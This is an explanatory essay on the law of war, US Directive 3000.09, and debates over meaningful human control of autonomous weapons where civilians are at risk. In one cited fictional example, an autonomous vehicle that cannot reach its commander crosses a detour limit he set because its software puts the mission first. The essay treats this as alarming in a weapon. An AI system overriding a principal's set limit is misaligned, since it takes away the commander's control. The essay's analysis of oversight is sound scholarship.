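# Military doctrine and human judgement over autonomous weapons where civilians are at risk

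## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting and what doctrine does

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack a target without further action by an operator. Such weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. More recently, armed forces have put image recognition into small attack drones and begun to use software at their headquarters that proposes targets for officers to approve. The law of war already applies to all these weapons and software, but governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own treaty. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported in November 2026 that a conference in Geneva had given its experts two more years to work on the question. In the meantime, each armed force largely decides for itself how much of an attack to leave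 to a machine, and records its decision in policy and in doctrine, the official teaching on how a force plans and fights.

### One attack, step by step

American forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior officers of the American services, list the first five in the latest public edition of their targeting doctrine: find, fix, track, target and engage. Handbooks such as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* add the sixth, assess, and call the whole sequence the kill chain, as soldiers do.

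Suppose a surveillance drone's camera picks up a truck with long tubes on the back at the edge of a village. This is the find step, which detects something that may be worth attacking. In the fix step, analysts work out exactly where the truck is and what it is, such as a rocket launcher or a vehicle carrying drainpipes. Soldiers call the second task positive identification, and Italy, in a national reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), placed it in this step for targets that appear late. The track step keeps a sensor on the truck so that nobody loses it while the staff work.

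Officers make most of the decisions in the target step. They choose a weapon and check whether the target is beside anything on the no-strike list, a register of protected places that forces may not attack without special authority. They also predict how many civilians the blast would hurt (collateral damage estimation), which determines how senior the person who approves or rejects the strike must be. The next step, engagement, covers the weapon's release and flight. Forces then assess what the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

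Software can take over some of the work at each step. It can flag the shape in hours of video, label it a launcher, hold the camera on it, calculate the blast of several candidate bombs, steer the chosen one through its last seconds and compare pictures from before and after the strike. Much of this saves labour without changing who decides. But if software did the identifying, the officer who approves the strike may know only what the software reported about the truck. And if the weapon itself carries out every step from identification to release, the last human decision is to launch it, and nobody approves the particular strike.

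### The classes of weapon

Most discussion starts from the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which contains the definition of an autonomous weapon system given above. The Pentagon defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon system because it can find, attack and destroy a radar by itself.

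A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a given model. The system may search for and track potential targets, identify them, put the selected targets in order, time the shot and home in, as long as an operator decides what to attack. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries a warhead and dives onto its target, is an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. In earlier versions, an operator selected the target and flew the drone for most of the mission, but its guidance system could keep pursuing the target if the radio link failed.

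An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed so that an operator watching it can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Under the directive it is a kind of autonomous weapon, though people often treat it as a halfway class. The typical case is a battery that guards a base against incoming missiles when there are too many, moving too fast, for a crew to approve each shot.

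A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not release weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon announced one, a network of AI agents for its commanders. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would give commanders faster access to information while keeping human judgement at the centre of each targeting decision. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets would seem to fall outside it, although Just Security found it unclear where such agents belong.

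Academics and journalists more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who can only interrupt one. The first phrase roughly matches the semi-autonomous class and the second the operator-supervised class. The match is inexact because an operator who selects a formation of ten tanks has made one decision, not ten. If the operator hesitates or looks away, the attack does not happen when the operator is in the loop, but it goes ahead when the operator is on the loop.

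None of these labels specifies what the weapon is aimed at or where. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's definition, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch largely share, also covers missile interceptors and even landmines. (The Pentagon's directive nonetheless exempts mines from its rules.) Lundgren and Wood would keep a slightly amended version of that definition as a base and have writers add whatever else matters for their purpose, such as whether the system attacks people or objects. That seems right where civilians are concerned, because an interceptor over open sea and a drone searching a town for armed men can belong to the same class while having almost nothing else in common.

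The same machine can also move between classes depending on how people use it. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, which would make it operator-supervised: the drone can run the whole mission and a person may step in. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The Pentagon classes a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If a crew ignored those procedures, the same missile running the same software would in effect select the target itself.

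The Pentagon treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous for approval purposes. It also forbids commanders to use or modify a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without senior consent, apart from a few exempt uses such as defence against missile salvos. These rules work inside the organisation, but an investigator who has only the wreckage usually cannot tell which mode the operator chose, and public information often leaves it unclear what part a human played in an attack.

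### What the law requires a person to know

Three duties in the law of war govern an attack: distinction, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC sets them out in its legal casebook, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, gives the detailed rules. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it without ratifying it, and Israel never signed. Much of this law still binds those states as custom. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, describes proportionality as customary law and argues that the protocol's duty to verify a target only codified an existing rule.

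Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. So the person deciding whether to attack the truck has to know that it is a launcher and that the enemy is still using it as one. If the attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, he must presume that the person is, and a similar presumption applies to houses, schools and places of worship. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in his own name, holds that suspicion is never enough and that a commander who is unsure has to get more information before attacking. He criticises reported American strikes in Iraq in 2003 because the attackers had fairly good evidence that some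 high-ranking figure was in a building, but no firm knowledge of who it was.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Applying the rule means estimating both the harm and the advantage, then comparing them. If the target is a launcher on a truck near houses, someone must estimate who is likely to be in the houses at that hour and what the chosen weapon would do to them. They must also judge what destroying the launcher is worth that day. A camera cannot show that, because it depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy is about to do.

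The duty of precautions is the widest of the three. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and, when two targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that puts civilians at less risk. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A person therefore needs to know the alternatives and keep track of the target after the decision. The word "feasible" allows some flexibility. Quéguiner reads the law as obliging forces to use the best means reasonably available to them every time, but not as obliging a state to own the most modern sensors or guaranteeing that nobody makes a mistake.

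The protocol places the detailed duties of verification and choice on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For an autonomous weapon, the last such person may be whoever switched it on, who may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. Either that person must know enough in advance about the whole area and period of operation to fulfil these duties for anything the weapon might do, or somebody must limit the weapon until that is possible. In response, campaigners have proposed a standard of meaningful human control, while the Pentagon uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and its setting.

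### Law, policy, doctrine and rules of engagement

No minister or general can waive the law. It changes when states agree on a treaty, or slowly, as their practice hardens into custom.

A policy directive binds the department that issues it, but the department's leaders can replace it without a vote by the legislature. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the current Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the directive's senior review of new autonomous weapons for urgent military need. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

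Doctrine has less force than law. In the United States the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs publishes it for the services jointly, and it guides commanders but does not bind them. The preface to the American manual, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60, Joint Targeting*, states that the manual is not intended to restrict a commander's authority to organise the force and carry out the mission as he thinks best. Doctrine can also change without the public being told. The Joint Staff did not disclose its latest revision, from April 2026, and the public knows of it because Bloomberg saw a copy. In *Joint Targeting* (2013), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told American commanders in coalitions to follow allied doctrine that the United States had not ratified only where it was consistent with American law, regulations and doctrine.

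Doctrine matters because officers who have ten minutes to decide fall back on their training, which teaches doctrine. The directive also gives doctrine a formal role. Before the Pentagon fields a new autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the reviewers must verify that doctrine and training, together with the weapon's controls, have been shown to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement.

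Rules of engagement are binding orders for a particular operation. They specify who may fire, at what, where and with whose permission. For instance, they may forbid strikes within 500 metres of a village unless a general agrees. Commanders and their political superiors can tighten or loosen them from one day to the next, though never beyond what the law allows.

A place can be protected under any of these layers. One ally noted in a reservation to NATO doctrine that a building may be on the no-strike list only as a matter of policy, so attacking a listed building does not always break the law. An army that admits a strike broke its rules may therefore be admitting to anything from a war crime to a lapse in procedure.

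### What raises the risk to civilians

Humanitarian risk is the likelihood and scale of harm to civilians, aid workers and protected places such as schools and hospitals. It depends on the setting at least as much as on the class of weapon.

The most obvious risk is to civilians near the target. A weapon that homes on radar signals may satisfy the duty of distinction very well, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, but it cannot detect a family sheltering next to the antenna.

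A separate problem is that military targets can resemble civilians or civilian objects. A launcher can look like a lorry, and a fighter without a uniform can look like his neighbour, to both people and cameras. If the weapon or the analyst misidentifies the target, even a careful estimate of harm to bystanders starts from a false premise.

Information also goes out of date. Quéguiner argues that if time has passed between the decision and the attack, the attacker must update what he knows, in case the nature of the target has changed. This matters much more for a weapon that flies for half an hour and then searches than for a bomb that falls a minute after approval. Just Security describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a formation of tanks 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval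 covers hunting for them one by one. If the target were the truck carrying the launcher instead, civilians would be in danger if it drove off and a water tanker of much the same shape parked in its place.

Faster targeting is not necessarily safer. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to include the target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target is identified too late for that. Quéguiner, drawing on Human Rights Watch's work in Iraq in 2003, reports that estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets and badly for sudden ones, because the staff had no time to make them precise. An estimate also becomes less reliable if the strike comes long after the decision. Both problems can arise when a commander launches an autonomous weapon in a hurry and it strikes much later.

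The directive's main remedy is to require the weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. The Pentagon defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, so it does not promise to remove the risk.

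Whether the case is a strike, a rulebook or a laboratory experiment, five questions bring out how much human judgement was left in it.

1. Who decided? It may have been an operator at a screen, the commander who launched the weapon, or an official who approved its design years earlier.
2. What did they know about the target, about the people near it, and about how the machine had reached its result?
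3. How long did they have, and how old was their information when the weapon struck?
4. What limits had anyone set beforehand on area, time, type of target or expected harm?
5. Who answered for the result? In Quéguiner's account there are as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain of decision: the intelligence service answers for unreliable information, and the commander who had good information answers for using it badly.

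## The proposal of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on legal limits to weapons. The paper was a response to the British government, whose defence minister had told the House of Lords a few weeks earlier that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, provided its control system had properly assessed the legal principles. The two positions are compatible if "control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and used the word "meaningful" to ask for more control than that.

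### What the campaigners asked for

Article 36 wanted control over each attack, and most of its demands apply to the operator and the planners. They need adequate information about the area around the target, why any object is proposed as a target, the purpose of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. The operator must then start the attack by a positive act. Article 36 (2015) added that this act must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

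Article 36 wrote less about the weapon itself, though a planner can hardly learn why an object became a target unless the system can show the reason. The group accepted that some ships already carry guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles. Defenders of such guns argue that they are lawful because the operator understands what triggers the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set limits on either the area or the duration.

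Those in the chain of command who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may cover several objects, but in the group's view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each needed a timely human assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. This limit is probably the most restrictive part of the proposal. It would rule out a swarm that hunts scattered tanks one at a time, however carefully the commander had planned the launch.

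Later writers added technical detail. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) list four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control, although they want to replace the term: operators have proper training and a system that informs them clearly; they have a way to intervene and enough time to use it; testing has shown that the system behaves predictably; and a framework of accountability covers the system's whole life, from design to decommissioning.

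### Tracking and tracing

None of this settles how good the information must be, or what makes it fair to hold someone accountable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They started from work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons against acting, and if that process was their own. A person acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and adapt both conditions to it.

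Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what would have happened if the facts had been different. If a sensor correctly reports that there are no children at a target, it must also be true that the sensor would have reported children if they had been there. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail but turned out to be responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and a weapon with excellent test results could have the same defect.

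The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. They need not be able to stop the harm when it happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Likewise, a commander could be responsible for a strike she could not call off, if she knew this when she chose the weapon.

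A loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, is a good test of both conditions. In an invented example, the drone has a camera and attacks rocket launchers on lorries. A captain has ten minutes to decide whether to launch it. She knows that a patrol saw a launcher 40 minutes ago, and she knows the manufacturer's stated error rate. Once she has set a search area and a flying time of two hours, nobody approves the particular strike.

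One way to check tracking is to change one fact at a time. If the launcher drives away and only civilian lorries remain, the munition ought to attack nothing. It may attack them anyway if its software responds not to launch tubes but to something that happened to accompany them in the training pictures, such as mud-coloured canvas. Even a munition that recognised launchers perfectly would track only some of the captain's reasons, because it would not detect a family sheltering beside one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that engineers can make the machine more responsive, or someone can arrange its surroundings so that the difficult situations do not arise. Their example of the second remedy is a separate lane for driverless cars that cannot cope with cyclists. For the captain, the second remedy would mean choosing a search area with no families in it.

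Tracing can fail even if everybody means well. Suppose the developers know that the software sometimes mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers, but assume that officers will allow for it. The captain accepts responsibility for the strike, but her training was short and she overestimates the munition. Nobody both understands the machine and feels answerable for its use, so on this account the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody misused it.

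The theory sets no threshold for meaningful human control. Its proponents acknowledge that somebody must decide how reliable is reliable enough for a given purpose, and whose reasons count. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, fully aware of its limits, also satisfies both of the theory's conditions, so the attack would be under meaningful human control even though it was a war crime. That seems acceptable in a theory about who is to blame, but it means that control alone does not protect civilians.

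### Whether anybody is responsible

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap. He assumed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, then considered the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a truly autonomous system may do things they could not predict. The commander gave the order, but the order did not determine the target, so blaming her for the machine's choice would be unfair. The machine cannot suffer punishment, so holding it responsible makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, and his argument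 becomes stronger as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that the gap does not exist, because a hierarchy of people and a chain of their decisions always lead up to a weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. This shows that somebody can be named, but not that blaming them would be just, which was Sparrow's question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability need little more than a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. So a state might owe compensation for a burnt-out bus even when no court could fairly convict the officer who launched the weapon.

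A better reply, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to Roorda, is that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended. If a commander uses one elsewhere, the blame traces back to that culpable decision. Other critics, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since a person can control something from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that commanders can make the assessments that the procedures require. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who says a general would have to consider, among other things, how the weapon compares with one that a human operates, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff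 could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained.

In their view, a responsibility gap can arise, but armies can close it through training, and designers can close it by building systems that users can check. This weakens Sparrow's conclusion but does not refute it. A commander can foresee fairly well what a radar-seeking missile will do over open sea, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for it. Sparrow's argument still looks sound for a weapon whose behaviour changes after launch in ways that neither the commander nor its makers can anticipate.

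### The limits proposed by the Red Cross

Choosing the surroundings to suit the machine is close to what the ICRC has recommended since 2021. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) gives the legal reasoning. The ICRC counts each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something as an attack. It holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can assess anything after that, though it acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. The user must therefore meet all of their legal duties before launch, and the ICRC's proposals aim to keep the number of possible outcomes small enough for a person to assess.

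The ICRC proposes banning weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, since a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one preparing to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk.

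The ICRC proposes limits on all other autonomous weapons. The target should be a military objective by nature, such as a tank, a military radar or a warship. A hotel where troops are staying, or a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed, is a lawful target only while the military is using it, and a weapon working from a fixed description cannot detect when that use starts or stops. The weapon should operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Its area, duration and scale of use should be limited so that people can exercise judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack". A person should supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

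Armed forces already observe similar limits with most autonomous weapons other than mines. They use them against missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces are relaxing these limits as they buy loitering munitions and swarms and use AI in targeting.

### Why the size of the area matters

A rough calculation shows what the limits achieve. All the figures in it are invented. Call it a false match when the munition's software takes a civilian object for a target. Then:

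expected false matches = area searched × density of similar civilian objects × chance of a false match for each object

If the captain's munition searches 100 km² of farmland with 2 civilian lorries per km², and the software mistakes 2% of those lorries for launchers, the expected number of false matches is 100 × 2 × 0.02 = 4. If she confines the search to 5 km², the expected number drops to 0.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match falls from about 98% to about 18%.

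Engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.1% to get the same improvement over the full 100 km². That could take years and a great deal of new data, whereas an officer can draw a smaller box on a map in a minute. But she can do this only if she has a good idea of where the launcher is. Suppose there is one launcher and the software recognises it 90% of the time. More than four out of five matches in the large area would be civilian lorries, compared with fewer than one in five in the small area if the launcher is still there.

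The other limits affect the same calculation. Using the weapon only in places without civilians brings the density close to zero. Restricting the kind of target lowers the chance of a false match. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon triggered by the sound of a type of enemy submarine, while fleeing civilians may well drive the same sort of lorry as enemy soldiers. A limit on scale caps the damage, because a single munition can destroy only one lorry by mistake, while a salvo of ten could destroy all four.

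The formula's most serious omission is time. If a road through the 5 km² carries 30 civilian lorries an hour, another 60 will enter during a two-hour flight, and the expected number of false matches rises from 0.2 to 1.4. A circling munition also scans the same lorry repeatedly from new angles, and each scan is another chance of error. Errors are rarely independent, so software that mistakes one aid lorry for a launcher may well mistake the whole convoy. The 2% presumably comes from tests, and dust, darkness or enemy decoys could raise it. The formula also counts an empty lorry the same as one full of refugees, and it leaves out anyone standing next to a real launcher.

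Even 0.2 may be too high to be lawful. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate such a weapon where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. A commander who estimates that this will happen on nearly one launch in five would have trouble denying that she expected it. This is a reason to apply the limits together, as the ICRC proposes, rather than rely on a small box alone.

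### The complaint that the term is vague

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and isn't part of the existing law of war. They report that the United States, which prefers its own standard of appropriate human judgement, criticises the term as subjective and ambiguous. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, attributed part of the problem to people using the phrase without saying what is to be controlled, which could be a weapon system, its critical functions, or individual attacks. A general who tests a weapon thoroughly and then releases it over a whole province has some control over the system but almost none over individual attacks.

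That objection is partly fair, but it applies less to the original proposal, which specified individual attacks. Some vagueness is also normal in this field. The law already forbids "excessive" civilian harm, and as Article 36 observed, nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive. The ICRC's limits are easier to apply because an inspector can check how large the search area was and how long the weapon flew. But they don't set a number of hours or square kilometres, so somebody would have to choose the figures for each weapon and setting.

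### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues make a more fundamental objection. They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, and they argue that this does not suit war. An enemy can jam the radio link that oversight depends on, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. Armies do not constantly supervise even their human soldiers. Many Western forces teach mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, intended result and acceptable risks, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues propose that the machine should be such a subordinate. They call this meaningful human command, a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. She used it for directives that fix in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, modelled on the instructions patients leave for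 their doctors.

Their worked example is fictional and involves no strike. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and he chooses one with some tree cover. He tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, of any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of it partway through and approves.

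Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, which is hard to object to in an ambulance but alarming in a weapon. The commander had set a limit, the link failed, and the machine crossed the limit because its software ranked the purpose of the mission higher. If the limit had been the edge of a search area with a village on the other side, approval partway through could have come too late.

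Their criticism also targets a narrow version of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a continuous link to the weapon, and a search area chosen before launch still applies when radio contact is lost. By contrast, *Operationalising human control*, published on the Australian military website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. It accepts that armies may have to give up some speed by designing and using autonomous systems at a pace people can follow.

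The two camps differ most over prediction. Hepworth and colleagues say that it may not always be possible to predict what the machine will do, and they aim to shape its choices through constraints and preferences that resemble the commander's own. They admit that verifying this is an open problem, that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that soldiers may come to treat a capable machine as a comrade. The ICRC holds that nobody may use a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. Mission command among people can tolerate some unpredictability because a lieutenant who oversteps his orders answers for it himself. Because a machine cannot answer for its actions, its commander has to answer for what it does on its own initiative as well as for her own orders, and she can fairly do that only if she had a reasonable idea of what it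 would attack.

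## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, the year before the campaign group Article 36 wrote about meaningful human control. According to Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, no country had published such a detailed policy before.

The main rule has barely changed since. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is broader than approving each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), people need not control the weapon manually, but they must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who picks the munition, the area and the hour may therefore have exercised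 enough judgement, even if nobody approves the strike. Article 36 wanted control over each attack, which would restrict this practice much more.

The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, though the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports often claim it does. In June 2026 a Pentagon official added to the confusion by claiming, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this, and much of it is a procedure for approving weapons that attack with nobody in the loop.

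### What the standard requires in practice

The directive requires the operator's screen to show the system's status and to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Department of Defense also wants technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. That term might include the captain who launches a munition, or only the engineers who built it. If it means only the engineers, the captain could know which actions the weapon will perform itself but not why it selects one lorry over another.

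Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures, and they must look for unanticipated behaviour. Later changes to the system, including those from machine learning, require new tests to check that the safety features still work. Before fielding, the developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in operations. The demands for retesting and fast reprogramming could easily conflict in a war. If a munition starts attacking lorries that carry pipes, its users will want a fix that night, but the fix will need testing.

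The directive does not set an acceptable error rate. It has the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversee the work of setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Each service must certify that its operators know the weapon's capabilities, and the doctrine for its use, well enough to exercise appropriate judgement. It must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions. These requirements resemble the tracing condition in the previous section, under which somebody must understand the weapon and accept blame for its effects.

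The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of an autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This covers the general who approves an operation as well as the operator. Senior commanders in the field must also use the weapon only for the purposes for which it was designed, tested and approved. The directive has no penalties of its own, so anyone who breaks these rules is held accountable through the ordinary chain of command and military law.

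### The senior review

Every new weapon goes through a legal review and the normal purchasing process. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. To find out whether a weapon needs this senior review, officials work through a flow chart that comes down to four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use?
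2. Does it defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attack, with an operator supervising and only objects as targets?
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with an operator supervising and only objects as targets?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some kinds of electronic attack do?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the weapon needs no new senior review. A ship's automatic gun is exempt because the answer to the second question is yes. The captain's munition from the previous section, which searches farmland for rocket launchers on lorries, needs review because all four answers are no. An autonomous weapon designed to kill people needs review for the same reason. The three officials may approve either weapon.

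Whether a weapon needs review depends heavily on how the military service says it intends to use it. A drone that could select its own targets does not need review if the service intends to use it only against targets that an operator has chosen. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. All its members are federal employees or serving officers. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to make clearer who decides whether a review is necessary.

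Before development begins, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgement in the way planners expect to use the weapon, and that it respects the commander's limits on time and area. They also check that the design and the planned use together account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. Test plans and a preliminary legal review must be ready.

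This first check comes fairly late, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, or an equivalent milestone in the largest programmes. The trade news site Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told reporters the directive does not cover science and technology research. Engineers can therefore build and try out an autonomous prototype before any of the three officials has seen it.

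Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the research official. At this stage the service must have demonstrated that people can exercise appropriate judgement, and it must have a way to detect changes in the surroundings or incoming data large enough to cause failures. The full legal review must also be complete. Fielding means any operational use, so even a prototype must pass this stage before a service sends it to war. To use the weapon later against substantially different targets or in a substantially different setting, the service needs both approvals again. A munition approved for open desert would presumably need a new review before use in a suburb.

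Any of the four officials who take part in these reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require a review afterwards. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the duties to test the weapon realistically and design it for human judgement still apply, but the three officials who would have checked that these duties were met no longer do so. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of any waiver.

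It is hard to tell how often anyone has used the procedure. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official refused to discuss individual weapons at a briefing for campaigners. Congress has since required an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in a database of AI laws, indicates that the report must now cover legal reviews too. The report goes to the defence committees, so they may know how often the procedure has been used even if the public does not.

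### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 version "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported on the day of its release. He attributed the timing to a rule that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Most of the structure stayed the same, but several edits matter to civilians.

Some of the 2023 changes tightened the rules. The 2012 version required a weapon to finish its attack within the time the commander intended, and the 2023 version added the intended area and a check on risks to non-targets. It also defined "specific target group", a term that the 2012 version had left undefined even though the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on it. The Pentagon added its five ethical principles for AI as well, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended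 ways.

Other edits went the opposite way. The 2012 directive said that a semi-autonomous armed drone that lost its radio link must not start selecting targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. The effect may be small, since both versions require senior approval for a drone with a planned autonomous mode for lost links. But engineers could test the old rule by cutting the link and watching what the drone did, whereas the new exemption depends on which modes the service intends.

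The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause drops that restriction, but another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, so they are probably still mandatory. The Pentagon also widened the exemption for defensive weapons. It used to cover the defence of crewed bases and vehicles, and now also covers the defence of uncrewed ones, as well as networked weapons placed away from the base they protect. Such a weapon might be much closer to civilian homes than a gun inside the base.

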